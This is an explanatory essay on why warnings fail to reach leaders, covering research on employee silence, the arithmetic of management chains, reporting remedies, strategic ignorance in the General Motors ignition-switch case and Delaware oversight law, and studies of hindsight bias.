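Employees with bad news for a manager may worry about their careers. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin, 2003) cites studies by Read (1962) and by Roberts and O'Reilly (1974), which found that subordinates play down negative information when they report to superiors. The filtering seems to be strongest among people who want promotion and do not trust their supervisor, although the evidence is inconsistent. If the finding about promotion is right, it is a problem, because warnings have to pass through middle managers, who are likely to be ambitious.

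Milliken and colleagues then interviewed 40 full-time employees who were studying part-time for an MBA. Thirty-four of them said they had at some point felt unable to raise an issue with their bosses, even though they thought it was important. They mentioned these worries about speaking up:

- others would see them as a troublemaker or complainer (30 percent);
- they would damage relationships they relied on (27.5 percent);
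- it would make no difference (25 percent);
- they would lose a promotion or their job (22.5 percent);
- it would hurt or embarrass somebody else (20 percent).

Losing a job or a promotion ranked only fourth among the worries, so a company that bans retaliation addresses just one of them. An employee known as difficult can suffer lasting harm without any formal punishment, because colleagues stop sharing information and cooperating.

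Twenty-six of the 34 also believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were keeping quiet too. "Everybody knew there was a problem, but people didn't speak up," one said. This differs from the usual picture of a lone engineer who sees what others miss. If ten people know about a danger and each assumes that speaking up is pointless, their manager won't hear about it from any of them.

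The sample was small and came entirely from one university's business classes, and 30 percent of the participants worked in financial services. They had mostly kept quiet about things like an incompetent colleague, a bad process or unfair pay. People may speak up more readily when lives are at risk, but Ben Powers at Marshall would not go over his boss's head even though he thought it was too cold to launch Challenger.

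Morrison and Milliken set out a theory of such silence in 2000. In their short version, *Sounds of Silence*, they trace it to two causes. Top managers fear negative feedback, especially from subordinates, and many believe that employees are self-interested, that management knows best, and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers ask for little feedback and react badly when they get it. Employees then talk among themselves. If someone criticizes a plan and later misses a promotion, the story that the criticism was the reason may spread even if it is false. Managers may take the silence for agreement.

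This was an untested theory, but later research supports parts of it. *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence* reports a survey in which employees' silence was associated with the attitudes of supervisors and top managers and with opportunities to communicate. NYU Stern, the business school where Morrison taught, summarizes an experiment and two surveys, including one of health-care workers. People who felt powerless held back more of what they had to say, but the effect was much weaker when they thought their supervisor was open to input.

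Researchers disagree about how much of the silence comes from fear. SIOP, a professional society of organizational psychologists, cites some evidence that apathy is more common than fear. Frightened employees need protection, but apathetic ones need to see that an earlier report changed something. Some workers at Boeing's Renton factory, for example, doubted that a report would change anything.

This research leaves out most of the formal reporting used in industrial safety. Psych Safety's *Employee Voice and Silence* summarizes a recent review by Morrison, who found 158 papers from 2014 to 2021 in leading journals. She defines voice as informal, voluntary communication intended to improve things. That excludes the reports NASA required from Marshall on problems with Criticality 1 parts, as well as most inspections and incident reports. The research therefore explains quite well why Powers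 kept quiet, but less well why Marshall did not follow NASA's rule.

### Do more levels make it worse?

The economists Sah and Stiglitz argued in 1986 that extra levels of management should help, because a middle manager who knows that others will check a proposal can be less strict and so will pass more proposals up. Psychologists expect the opposite, because people who feel they have no control over the result lose interest in sending anything up.

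Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested the two predictions at a European consumer-goods company with about 50,000 employees. The company had invited staff to submit ideas online, and a middle manager decided whether to forward each one to senior managers for use across the company. In 9,765 decisions, middle managers forwarded fewer ideas in business units with steeper hierarchies. A laboratory study then suggested that lack of control was the main reason and that fear of criticism played only a small part.

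The field result is less certain than the number 9,765 suggests. The researchers measured steepness for each business unit, and the company had only three, so differences between the units other than size, which the researchers controlled for, might explain the result. An idea for a new package is also different from a safety warning. But the laboratory result fits the evidence on apathy and suggests that a company cannot solve the problem just by telling managers not to punish people.

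### What gets lost when nobody is afraid

Most of the losses of bad news in the six cases came from ordinary work that people did for understandable reasons, and did not require anyone to be afraid to speak up.

Summaries are the simplest example. They give senior managers the conclusion they need but tend to leave out the doubts about it, which take longer to explain and often do not change the recommendation. Don McCormack told the Columbia managers that there was "a lot of uncertainty", but not how far the analysts had stretched their formula. A general doubt like this is much easier to ignore than a specific one, because almost every engineering analysis has some uncertainty.

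Small doubts also add up in a way that summaries hide. Suppose the engineers responsible for each of the shuttle's 748 Criticality 1 items were 99.9 percent sure it was safe, and were right about the odds. Each could reasonably report "safe". If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one was wrong would be 1 − 0.999^748, or about 53 percent. A manager who read 748 reports of "safe" could not see this.

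Indicators can mislead leaders even when every figure is accurate. BP's injury rate reassured the executives without needing to be softened. Such rates are attractive because, unlike the danger of an explosion, they are easy to count, change from month to month and allow comparisons between sites.

Many problems also never get past the managers responsible for them. Managers usually escalate what they cannot settle themselves, which is sensible, since otherwise their bosses would have to settle everything. But a manager who wrongly believes that a problem is solved will not escalate it. Mulloy left the O-rings out of his call to Aldrich for this reason. The same person then decides both whether the answer is good enough and whether anyone else will check it. A rule that escalates problems based on how bad a failure would be, like NASA's for Criticality 1 parts, avoids this but sends many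 more items upward.

Bad news can also fail to pass from one company to another. A contractor that warns its customer may lose business, and Thiokol's engineers wrote their most alarming memos only to their own managers. An outside company may have no duty to warn anyone, as with Pfizer when it had doubts about Theranos.

Some people probably avoid writing down that a product is dangerous because the document could end up in court. The evidence for this in these cases is thin. Company lawyers briefed some of the Boeing employees who met the FAA's expert panel, and Boeing blacked out the legal memo that its board received after the Lion Air crash, but neither fact shows that a warning got lost. The problem is unusually hard to study from outside because the same legal caution also keeps the relevant papers from investigators.

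Schedule pressure makes all of this worse. Vaughan argues that scarce money and ambitious goals turned NASA's technical culture into a "culture of production", in which people valued efficiency, hierarchy and following rules. Because they had followed every rule, they felt sure they had done everything possible for safety. A tight schedule most affects how people handle ambiguous warnings, because the natural response to one is to take more time. It can also determine which problems people escalate, as it did with the rivets and the missing removal record at Renton.

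### The arithmetic of a chain

A chain of managers can lose most warnings even if each manager passes on most of the ones they receive. Suppose a warning has to pass through five levels of management, and each level passes on 80% of the warnings it receives. Only about 33% of warnings (0.8^5) would reach the board.

Some improvements are worth much more than others:

| Arrangement | Warnings that reach the top |
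|---|---|
| Five levels, each passing on 80 percent | 33 percent |
| Four levels, each passing on 80 percent | 41 percent |
| Five levels, each passing on 90 percent | 59 percent |
| Five levels at 80 percent, plus a separate channel that works half the time | 66 percent |

The last figure comes from the chance that both channels fail, which is 0.67 × 0.5, or about 0.34. A mediocre second channel therefore helps more than halving the losses at every level.

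But this holds only if the two routes fail independently, and they often won't. People who are afraid to tell their supervisor may also be afraid to call a hotline, and a safety office that relies on a program's own analysis will tend to repeat the program's mistakes. Suppose the second channel still carries half of all warnings, but 90 percent of those that would have got through the chain anyway. It then carries only about 30 percent of the warnings the chain has stopped, and the share that gets through by either route is 53 percent, not 66. A company should therefore judge its hotline by how often it brings in something that line managers had not reported, since the total number of calls is a very poor measure of this.

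The assumption that every level passes on the same share of bad news is also doubtful. If four levels each passed on 95 percent and a fifth passed on 40 percent, about 33 percent would reach the top, almost the same result as before. General training in speaking up would be mostly wasted in that company, because nearly all of the loss happens at one level. Balwani may have been the main point of loss at Theranos.

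The calculation also leaves out the concerns that leaders do not need to hear. Suppose a company has 200 concerns a year, of which two are serious. If each of five levels passes on 80 percent of everything, the top receives about 65 minor concerns, and each serious one has only about a one-in-three chance of getting there. If each level instead passes on 95 percent of the serious concerns and 30 percent of the minor ones, each serious concern has a 77 percent chance of reaching the top, and hardly any minor ones do. A hierarchy that filters well is therefore better than one that filters little. But managers have to tell serious concerns from minor ones, and they are worst at this when a warning is ambiguous.

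### How well the usual remedies work

Directors often hear that they should give employees a direct line to the board. One could have helped the longtime manager at Renton, but Tyler Shultz effectively had one at Theranos and it did not help. Volume is also a problem. If one in a hundred of Boeing's more than 150,000 employees wrote to the board each year, it would receive at least 1,500 letters, or about six every working day. Whoever sorted them would become a new filter. The line is most useful if that person does not work for the managers the letters are about.

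Morrison and Milliken recommend ways for employees to speak up anonymously. The best-known example in aviation is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, though it is confidential rather than strictly anonymous. Pilots, mechanics and controllers give their names so that analysts can call them back, and NASA then removes the names. The FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. They therefore have something to gain from reporting, and the agency they report to neither employs nor punishes most of them.

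The system collects many reports, which is good evidence that protection and a trusted recipient encourage people to write. It is much harder to show that the system prevents accidents, because flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better engines and cockpit warning systems. Companies that copy the system without the immunity or the outside agency can also expect less from it. Employees' willingness to report a problem also doesn't guarantee that it will be fixed. Boeing's employees, for example, did use its Speak Up program to complain about the removal instruction.

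Anonymity helps with only some of the worries that Milliken and colleagues recorded. It can protect people from punishment and from a reputation as a complainer, but it doesn't help those who think speaking up is useless, and it may make them more pessimistic if they never learn what happened to their report.

An independent technical authority goes further, because engineers outside a program can halt it until they are satisfied. But formal independence is not enough if those engineers rely on the program's own analysis. In the chain calculation, Columbia's safety staff and the FAA in the MCAS case were second channels that failed together with the first.

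The Starliner decision in 2024 is more encouraging, but one case cannot show how much the formal authority contributed. Independent engineers can also mistakenly stop things that are safe, which is a real drawback and one reason programs resist them.

None of these remedies has much support from controlled experiments that measure accidents, because serious accidents are so rare that a trial would need a huge number of plants or many decades. The research instead measures whether people speak up, which happens well before anyone fixes the problem. The strongest argument for each remedy is that it addresses a documented cause of failure, so companies should choose among them by finding out where their own warnings stop. A hotline is a poor remedy for BP's problem, for example, because the executives already had the audits.

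### Accidents that no report could prevent

The sociologist Charles Perrow would have expected only limited benefits from any of this. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people manage them, because they are both complex and tightly coupled. Complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that nobody can foresee and therefore nobody can report. Tight coupling means that one step follows another too quickly for people to work out what is happening and intervene. His leading example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979.

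He also thought that safety measures could make matters worse, because each added device is one more part that can interact with the others. The flood of alarms before the Toledo fire shows how safety devices can add to the operators' burden.

Perrow's argument does not explain the six cases very well. In each case, somebody had noticed the problem long before the disaster: the O-rings, the foam, the state of the refinery, the single sensor, the removal records or the bad tests. Vaughan concludes that not all accidents are preventable but that Challenger and Columbia were, because the problems behind both had developed for years. However, the six cases cannot show that Perrow was wrong in general, because they became well known for the warnings that people missed, and accidents of the kind he described would not be among them.

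Even so, one difference between the two shuttle accidents supports him a little. Vaughan notes that worried engineers left a trail of memos about the O-rings before Challenger, but that there was no such trail about the foam before Columbia. NASA had expected damage to the shuttle's tiles from the beginning and had treated it as a maintenance cost. A perfect reporting system would have had very little to pass on before Columbia's launch, because few people at NASA thought there was anything to report.

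The main reply to Perrow comes from researchers who study high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology with very few accidents. They have looked at nuclear power plants, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, among others. In *NASA Cultures*, the political scientist Todd La Porte says these organizations have great technical skill, strict quality checks, spare capacity and decentralized decisions, and are unusually willing to reward people who discover and report errors, without assigning blame. He adds that they have to care about production as well as safety, since a shuttle program also fails if it never flies.

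Rewarding people for finding errors addresses both fear and apathy, which makes it more promising than only guaranteeing that they won't be punished. Decentralizing decisions also helps, because if the person who sees the danger can stop the work, the warning does not have to pass through five levels intact. Rocha would not have needed Linda Ham's agreement if his team had been able to order the pictures itself.

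It is less clear that these traits cause the good record. The researchers chose organizations that had few accidents and then described them, and careless organizations that have been lucky might share some of the same traits. A clean record at a nuclear plant is weak evidence of safety, for the same reason that five quiet years at a refinery are. It is stronger evidence for air traffic control, which handles so many flights that a serious weakness would soon cause collisions. But air traffic control also gets rapid feedback from near misses, and a company that rarely comes close to disaster gets much less of this feedback.

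La Porte acknowledges that researchers know least about how organizations maintain these habits over decades. He places some hope in outside "watchers", such as congressional committees and investigating boards, who keep up the pressure when an organization's own attention fades. They would be a valuable second channel, provided they do not get most of their information from the managers they watch.

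## Leaders who avoid finding out: strategic ignorance and willful blindness

A leader who doesn't ask can miss a warning even when nobody below has softened it. Linda Ham stopped the requests for pictures of Columbia's wing, Boeing's directors put off their own investigation between the two crashes, and Theranos's directors did not press Holmes after October 2015. Any of them may have been avoiding an unwelcome answer, but they may also have been busy or have trusted what they had already heard.

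By 2004, engineers at General Motors (GM) knew that the ignition switch in some of its small cars could turn off while the car was moving. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, after at least 13 people had died. Its chief executive, top lawyer and directors had learned of the defect only weeks or days before the recall.

### Five kinds of not knowing

Suppose again that a cable-car company has a fraying cable. After an accident, its chief executive says that she did not know.

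| Kind | Test | What the chief executive did |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent ignorance | Did she lack any good reason to ask? | She read a clean inspection report, but the cable had a hidden flaw |
| Negligence | Would a careful person in her job have asked? | She forgot that the inspection was due |
| Strategic ignorance | Would she have asked if the answer could not cost her anything? | She put off the inspection because a bad result would close the line over the holidays |
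| Willful blindness | Did she think the cable was very probably bad, and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it? | She was almost sure that it was fraying and sent the inspector home |
| Plausible deniability | Did she arrange things so that nobody could prove what she knew? | She discussed the cable only in person and told people not to write anything down |

Negligence, strategic ignorance and plausible deniability overlap. A court can find an executive negligent without learning why she failed to ask about a risk, but strategic ignorance depends on her motive. That motive is hard to test because nobody can observe what she would have done if a bad result had no consequences for her. Plausible deniability depends on whether others can prove what she knew, so she may have it even if she knew everything about the risk.

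Alito (2011), in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.*, explained when American courts may treat willful blindness as knowledge, in a dispute over deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, had copied all but the cosmetic features of a fryer made by its competitor SEB. It then asked an American patent lawyer whether it could sell its version, but did not mention the copying. SEB had to show that Pentalpha knew it was encouraging others to infringe a patent. The U.S. Supreme Court held that willful blindness was enough, and set two requirements:

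1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that the fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

Recklessness, negligence and indifference to a known risk do not meet this test. Justice Kennedy dissented because he thought willful blindness was not knowledge and should not replace it.

The second requirement protects leaders who merely fail to ask. Pentalpha did consult an adviser, but it lost because it had withheld the most important fact from that adviser. An executive could do something similar by ordering a safety review that excludes the doubtful equipment.

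### Why ignorance can be useful

The sociologist Linsey McGoey argues in *The Logic of Strategic Ignorance* (2012) that ignorance can help people and institutions obtain resources, deny liability after a crisis, and keep their reputation as experts by insisting that nobody could have predicted what happened. They can benefit without plotting to stay ignorant, by exploiting gaps in knowledge that they did not create.

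This explains why organizations may tolerate gaps in knowledge that look easy to fill. But ignorance is just as useful afterwards to a leader who did not seek it, so benefiting from it is weak evidence that the leader meant to avoid finding out.

Experiments can test the motive more directly. In a 2007 study, the economists Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang asked students to choose either $6 for themselves and $1 for a stranger or $5 each. About three-quarters chose the equal split. In a second version, students saw only their own payment, and the $6 option was equally likely to give the stranger $1 or $5. They could click a button to find out which for free, but 44 percent did not. Among students for whom the $6 option would leave the stranger with $1, fewer than 40 percent now chose the equal split.

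That comparison involved fewer than 20 students on each side, but many researchers have since repeated the experiment. *Ignorance by Choice* (Vu, Soraperra, Leib and colleagues, 2023) combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 people. Forty percent of participants avoided easily available information about how their choice affected someone else. When people could avoid the information, generous choices were 15.6 percentage points less common than when they received it automatically. If the whole difference came from those who stayed ignorant, about 39 percent of them (15.6 ÷ 40) would have been generous if they had been told.

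Vu and colleagues found evidence that people use ignorance as an excuse, so that they can be selfish and still think well of themselves. This result applies only loosely to executives, because the participants were deciding about small sums and knew they could get the answer with one click. An executive who wants to know whether a car is safe may need months of engineering work, and could go to prison for the wrong decision.

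In another of Dana's experiments, the stranger got $1 only if two people both picked the selfish option. Either could have prevented this alone, but most still picked the selfish option. Similarly, safety decisions at GM passed through committees, where every member could leave the decision to someone else.

### General Motors' ignition switch

In March 2014 GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He and his law firm interviewed more than 230 people and collected over 41 million documents. He summarized the findings for the Senate in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* (2014).

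A single engineer had approved an ignition switch that fell far below GM's own specification. A bump or a heavy key ring could move the key from "run" to "accessory", which disabled the airbags and shut off the engine, and with it the power steering and power brakes. The engineers who investigated the stalling in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that the airbags were also disabled, and they classed the problem as a matter of customer convenience. Several committees then debated whether a repair was worth the cost, and rejected the proposals because there was no "acceptable business case".

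In 2006 the GM engineer who had approved the ignition switch quietly authorized a stronger one without changing the part number. GM investigators later could not understand why the newer cars had so many fewer accidents. When they asked him, he said he had never changed the switch.

The committees continued to discuss the problem for years. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas's complaint that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" and that he could not identify anyone who had made a decision. Employees called it the "GM nod" when everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out, and the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed outward at others.

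In 2009 a predecessor of Mary Barra, GM's chief executive at the time of the recall, came close to hearing about the problem when he saw a presentation that covered the stalling. But according to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), it dealt only with reducing warranty costs and did not mention airbags, so he would not have learned from it that people were dying.

#### Words to avoid

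In 2008 GM gave its engineers a presentation on how to write about possible safety problems. The recommended replacements included "issue, condition, matter" for "problem" and "does not perform to design" for "defect", according to ABA Journal's *Did 'corporate speak' and PowerPoint lead to complacency at GM?* CNNMoney's *"Deathtrap," "widowmaker," "rolling sarcophagus"* (2014) reports that the presentation also warned against "Hindenburg", "powder keg" and "Kevorkianesque".

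Some of this was good advice. The presentation's model sentence described windshield wipers that ran for three or four seconds and then quit for seven or eight minutes, which is far more useful to an engineer than "unbelievable engineering screw-up". The advice to avoid the word "safety" is much harder to defend, because managers use that word to decide which reports to read first.

GM had reason to worry that its internal documents could be used against it in court. In 1973 one of its engineers calculated that deaths in fuel-tank fires cost the company $2.40 per car. A GM lawyer found the memo in 1981 and called the engineer's papers potentially some of the most harmful the company could have to produce in litigation. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a Chevrolet Malibu, and the memo was central to their case. A judge later cut the award to about $1.2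 billion.

Employees seem to have decided for themselves what not to write down. Valukas reported that some took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any, according to Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Staff also kept the word "stall" out of a bulletin to dealers because it might attract the regulator's attention.

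These practices mainly kept information from outsiders, so they are closer to plausible deniability than to strategic ignorance. But GM's own staff lost information too, because nobody took notes that a later investigator could have used. The 2008 presentation could not have caused the original mistake, which engineers had made three or four years earlier, but it may have made the mistake harder to correct.

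#### The lawyers

GM's lawyers had the best chance to correct the engineers, because they received injured customers' claims. A committee called the Roundtable could approve settlements of up to $1.5 million, and a second committee could approve up to $5 million. Only larger settlements went to the general counsel, Michael Millikin.

Outside law firms warned GM from 2010 that it might have to pay punitive damages over airbags that had failed to open. In April 2012 one firm linked those failures to the ignition switch. A year later an expert working for a victim's family took switches apart and found that GM had changed the design. In May 2013 another firm advised that a jury would almost certainly find the switch unreasonably dangerous. GM settled that case for $5 million, the most it could pay without the approval of its general counsel, Michael Millikin, so the case did not go to him.

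Valukas told the U.S. House of Representatives that he had found no sign that anyone settled a case to hide the defect. The lawyers may have chosen the figure to keep the case from GM's top lawyer, but a lawyer who can spend up to $5 million without asking will also quite often spend the full amount. Either way, the limit was based on what a case might cost GM, not on whether the car was dangerous, so the most alarming legal advice the company had received did not reach him.

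An article on Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, suggests that some of the carmaker's lawyers confused the job of a litigator, who tries to win or settle the case at hand, with that of a company adviser, who should tell the company that its cars are killing people.

In *Testimony of Michael P. Millikin*, Millikin (2014) said he first learned of the defect in the first week of February 2014 and that GM lawyers "didn't do their jobs". He now required staff to bring him every case involving a death or serious injury before it settled or went to trial. This is a much better rule because it depends on the harm rather than the size of the settlement.

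Barra testified that she knew in December 2013 that GM was studying a problem with the Chevrolet Cobalt, but learned only on January 31, 2014, that it involved the ignition switch. She had become chief executive two weeks earlier. Before that she had run product development, and an executive who reported to her for a time had been looking for a solution since 2012. She said he never told her about it.

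#### How far to trust the report

GM paid for the investigation, and Valukas's firm had worked for it before. When the U.S. Department of Justice settled a criminal case with GM in September 2015, it addressed the agreement to Valukas and two colleagues as the company's lawyers. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) called his report "little more than an elaborate whitewash". The center pointed out that he had not established who chose the weaker of two available switch designs in 2001, and that he had set aside 2,004 reports of deaths and injuries that GM itself had filed with the regulator.

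GM admitted in the 2015 agreement that it had failed to disclose a safety defect and misled consumers, and it paid $900 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney Southern District New York Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (2015). GM had by then acknowledged 15 deaths. DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reported 124 deaths linked to the defect.

Prosecutors dated the failure to disclose from the spring of 2012. Valukas had told the House that he found nobody who had deliberately withheld what they considered safety information. Both can be true despite the tension between them, because a company can know enough to have a legal duty even if each employee thinks someone else is handling the problem. Valukas also found that the top executives did not know. That finding rests partly on a search of their emails and hard drives, so it is better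 supported than their word alone. But such a search would miss spoken conversations, and GM's employees had learned to be careful about what they wrote.

On this evidence, neither Barra nor Millikin meets the test for willful blindness. Nothing shows that they believed the cars were probably defective, or that they took steps to avoid finding out.

### Why GM's directors were not liable

GM's shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf. As Glasscock (2015) described the claim in *In re General Motors Company Derivative Litigation*, the shareholders wanted the directors to pay because they did not know about the defect until February 2014, not because they were complicit in it. He took the shareholders' factual allegations as true and still dismissed the suit.

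According to the complaint, no single board committee was responsible for vehicle safety, and nobody had to report serious defects to the board. The directors had also dismantled some of their risk oversight. They created a finance and risk committee in August 2010 and a chief risk officer position that October. In November 2011 they gave the risk officer's duties to the company's general auditor, and in August 2012 they closed the committee and moved its work to the audit committee.

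The shareholders called this "sticking its head in the sand". Glasscock found that the auditor still reported on risk much as before, and that the board regularly heard about the company's 25 biggest risks. One of these was "quality", which covered product problems serious enough to cause a large recall. Glasscock therefore concluded that the shareholders only wanted a better system, and Strine later cited that conclusion in the Blue Bell case.

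A slide from March 2012 shows what such a system could miss. It listed incidents "resulting in customer death/injury" among the events that could expose GM to risk. On the next page, the action required from management and the board was "none". The shareholders' lawyer said there was no sign that any director had asked why customers were dying. Glasscock replied that the same page named people responsible for reducing the risk.

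The shareholders also argued that the directors had ignored warnings. The judge found no warnings that had reached the directors, and he distinguished between a board that receives no information and one that knowingly disregards signs that its information systems are failing. When he asked what motive the directors could have had for neglecting their duty, the shareholders' lawyer cited only GM's culture, including the nod and the salute.

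The Delaware Supreme Court's *In Re General Motors Company* (2016) upheld the dismissal in a short order, the day after the court received the case for decision. The result might be less certain today. GM's board had a process for discussing risk, which Blue Bell's lacked. But Boeing's board had one too, and Zurn let the suit over the 737 MAX proceed because that process did not address airplane safety.

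### Does the law reward not knowing?

Because these suits depend so much on what directors knew, the Delaware rulings leave directors in one of four positions:

| What the directors did | What usually happens to the suit |
|---|---|
| Made no effort to monitor a central risk | It can proceed (Blue Bell, 737 MAX) |
| Set up a system, and no clear warning arrived | The court dismisses it (AmSouth, GM) |
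| Received reports of problems that managers were working on | The court dismisses it (Boeing door plug) |
| Received a clear warning and knowingly ignored it | It can proceed (737 MAX, between the crashes) |

The bad-faith standard rewards not knowing to some extent. Directors are very safe if they have a reporting system that never brings them anything alarming, though they cannot get the same protection by abolishing the system. The law gives them little reason to ask what the system leaves out, and a director who does ask may receive a warning that a court could later hold against the whole board.

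The contrary argument is that the duty of oversight exists to punish deliberate ignorance, especially through its second branch, which covers conscious failure to monitor. The door plug ruling also suggests that directors take on little legal risk by learning of a problem, since they are normally protected if they make an honest attempt to deal with it. A director who asks about problems and acts on them is therefore safer than one who never set up a system for reporting them.

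This argument seems right about boards that make no effort, but it explains little about boards that make a modest effort and stop there. GM's directors did not need to avoid information about dangerous cars, because the existing system already gave them very little.

The incentive is probably weak in practice, though. Insurers were to pay the whole 737 MAX settlement, and a hidden defect harms a company whether or not its directors knew about it. GM's recalls cost about $1.5 billion in the first half of 2014 alone. Nothing in the court record suggests that a GM director avoided asking a question for fear of being sued.

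Fear of lawsuits seems to have affected employees much more. They had been avoiding taking notes and using certain words, and large punitive awards had given the company a reason to encourage this. Federal law added another incentive, because a carmaker has five working days to notify the regulator once it decides that a defect affects safety. An honest company needs time to make that decision, but calling a stall a "convenience" problem also postpones the deadline. GM paid a $35 million penalty for missing it.

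Holding directors liable for what they should have known would remove the advantage of ignorance. But it might also make good people refuse to serve, as Allen worried, and lead boards to demand more reports than they could read. Requiring certain facts to go to the top automatically, as Millikin did with fatal accidents, looks more promising. In the experiments, people behaved better when they received the information without having to ask. Vu's *Combatting Willful Ignorance* similarly suggests making the ethical option the default. It also suggests that less moralizing might make people less inclined to avoid information, though researchers still need to test this systematically.

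### Unwilling or too busy?

The strongest rival explanation for leaders' ignorance is limited attention. If GM received 1,000 injury claims in a year and Millikin spent half an hour on each, that would take 500 hours, about a quarter of his working time. He had to leave most of them to others, and a leader who delegates will sometimes miss something terrible without meaning to.

*A Failure to Start*, an article in ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, defends GM's legal department. It argues that claims about the ignition switch were a small part of a large and noisy total, that junior lawyers were afraid of raising false alarms, and that their seniors were occupied with a financial crisis, the bankruptcy of a major supplier and then GM's own bankruptcy in 2009. It also argues that chance alone would make claims about some parts rise for several years in a row. A simple calculation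 supports this. If claims about a part vary at random, four yearly totals will be in rising order one time in 24, so a company that tracks 100 parts should expect about four such runs.

This defense is good for the years before 2010 but poor for 2012 and 2013. By then the bankruptcy was over, and outside lawyers had told GM in writing that the switch might be disabling the airbags, so nobody needed to find a pattern in the numbers. The article concedes that GM's senior lawyers were isolated from their staff, and that Valukas may have been too lenient with them.

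Several kinds of evidence could separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If leaders are too busy | If leaders are avoiding the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which information they miss | Anything long or hard to read, whether good or bad | Mostly whatever would force them to act |
| What they do when work eases | They catch up | They still do not ask |
| What they do when someone tells them directly | They act on it | They dispute it or order more study |
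| How much trouble they take | None, since avoiding a report also takes effort | They cancel reviews, narrow them or keep them off paper |
| What happens if knowing carries no penalty | Little changes | They start asking |

By these tests, the evidence on GM's top executives mostly points to scarce attention and poor reporting rather than deliberate avoidance. GM notified the regulator a week after Barra learned about the switch, though a committee of executives had been considering the problem since the previous year. The directors' decision to close the risk committee fits either explanation. Some employees below them made an effort to keep things off paper, which lack of time cannot explain. The engineer who denied changing the switch went further and deceived his colleagues.

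The experiments also need this comparison, because someone who does not click a button may be hurrying or uninterested. *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns* (2023), by the economists Christine Exley and Judd Kessler, compared the usual experiment with versions in which staying ignorant could not protect anyone's self-image, using more than 6,000 participants. People still avoided a good deal of information in those versions. The wish to look good in their own eyes or others' explained some of the avoidance, but substantially less than earlier work had suggested.

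Nobody seems to have run a similar test on directors, although part of it would be fairly easy. Software for distributing board papers can record which documents each director opens, so a company could check whether its directors skip long or alarming reports.

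## Judging warnings after the disaster: hindsight bias

Investigators and judges know how a case ended before they start, and this can make the warnings look clearer than they were. Psychologists distinguish hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome as more foreseeable once you know it, from outcome bias, the tendency to think worse of a decision because it turned out badly.

Suppose the fraying cable at the cable-car company snaps. Someone with hindsight bias would think the mechanic's note had made it obvious that this would happen. Someone with outcome bias might accept that the risk had looked small, but would still blame the chief executive more for taking it than if the cable had held.

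### Knowing how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff ran the best-known early experiments. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes how he gave students in Israel a 150-word account of an unfamiliar event, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group read only the account. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the account.

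In one version, students who did not know the result gave the British a 34 percent chance of winning, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57 percent. Students who had read that the Gurkhas won gave the Gurkhas a 38 percent chance, compared with 21 percent among those who did not know the result. In all 24 such comparisons, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

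The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students who did not know the result rated the relevance of this fact at 4.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the British had won rated it at 5.8. An investigator reading old memos can make the same error, because the memo that fits the accident will stand out from the others.

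Some of this shift could be reasonable, since a person who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about the Gurkhas. Fischhoff's second experiment mostly avoids this problem by giving 80 students an outcome and asking them to answer as they would have without it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, he asked students to guess what others who did not know the outcome had answered, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. That experiment most resembles an accident inquiry, which has to work out what managers could have seen at the time.

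People also misremember their own predictions. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. Officials who testified after the Challenger accident about what they would have done with a fuller warning may therefore have been honest but wrong. An estimate written down beforehand, such as the FAA's figure for how often MCAS would cause a crash, is much better evidence.

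### How large the bias is

Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. In *Hindsight Bias*, a 2025 study of 431 Brazilians, Seda and colleagues found no significant difference, and measured an effect of 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The two failed studies may come from a single project, since both also tested for a link with depression and describe their results in similar words.

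The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. If people's likelihood estimates follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who knows the outcome will give it a higher likelihood than a randomly chosen person who doesn't about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no bias. An earlier analysis of 122 studies, *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991), reported a correlation of 0.17, or about 0.35 standard deviations.

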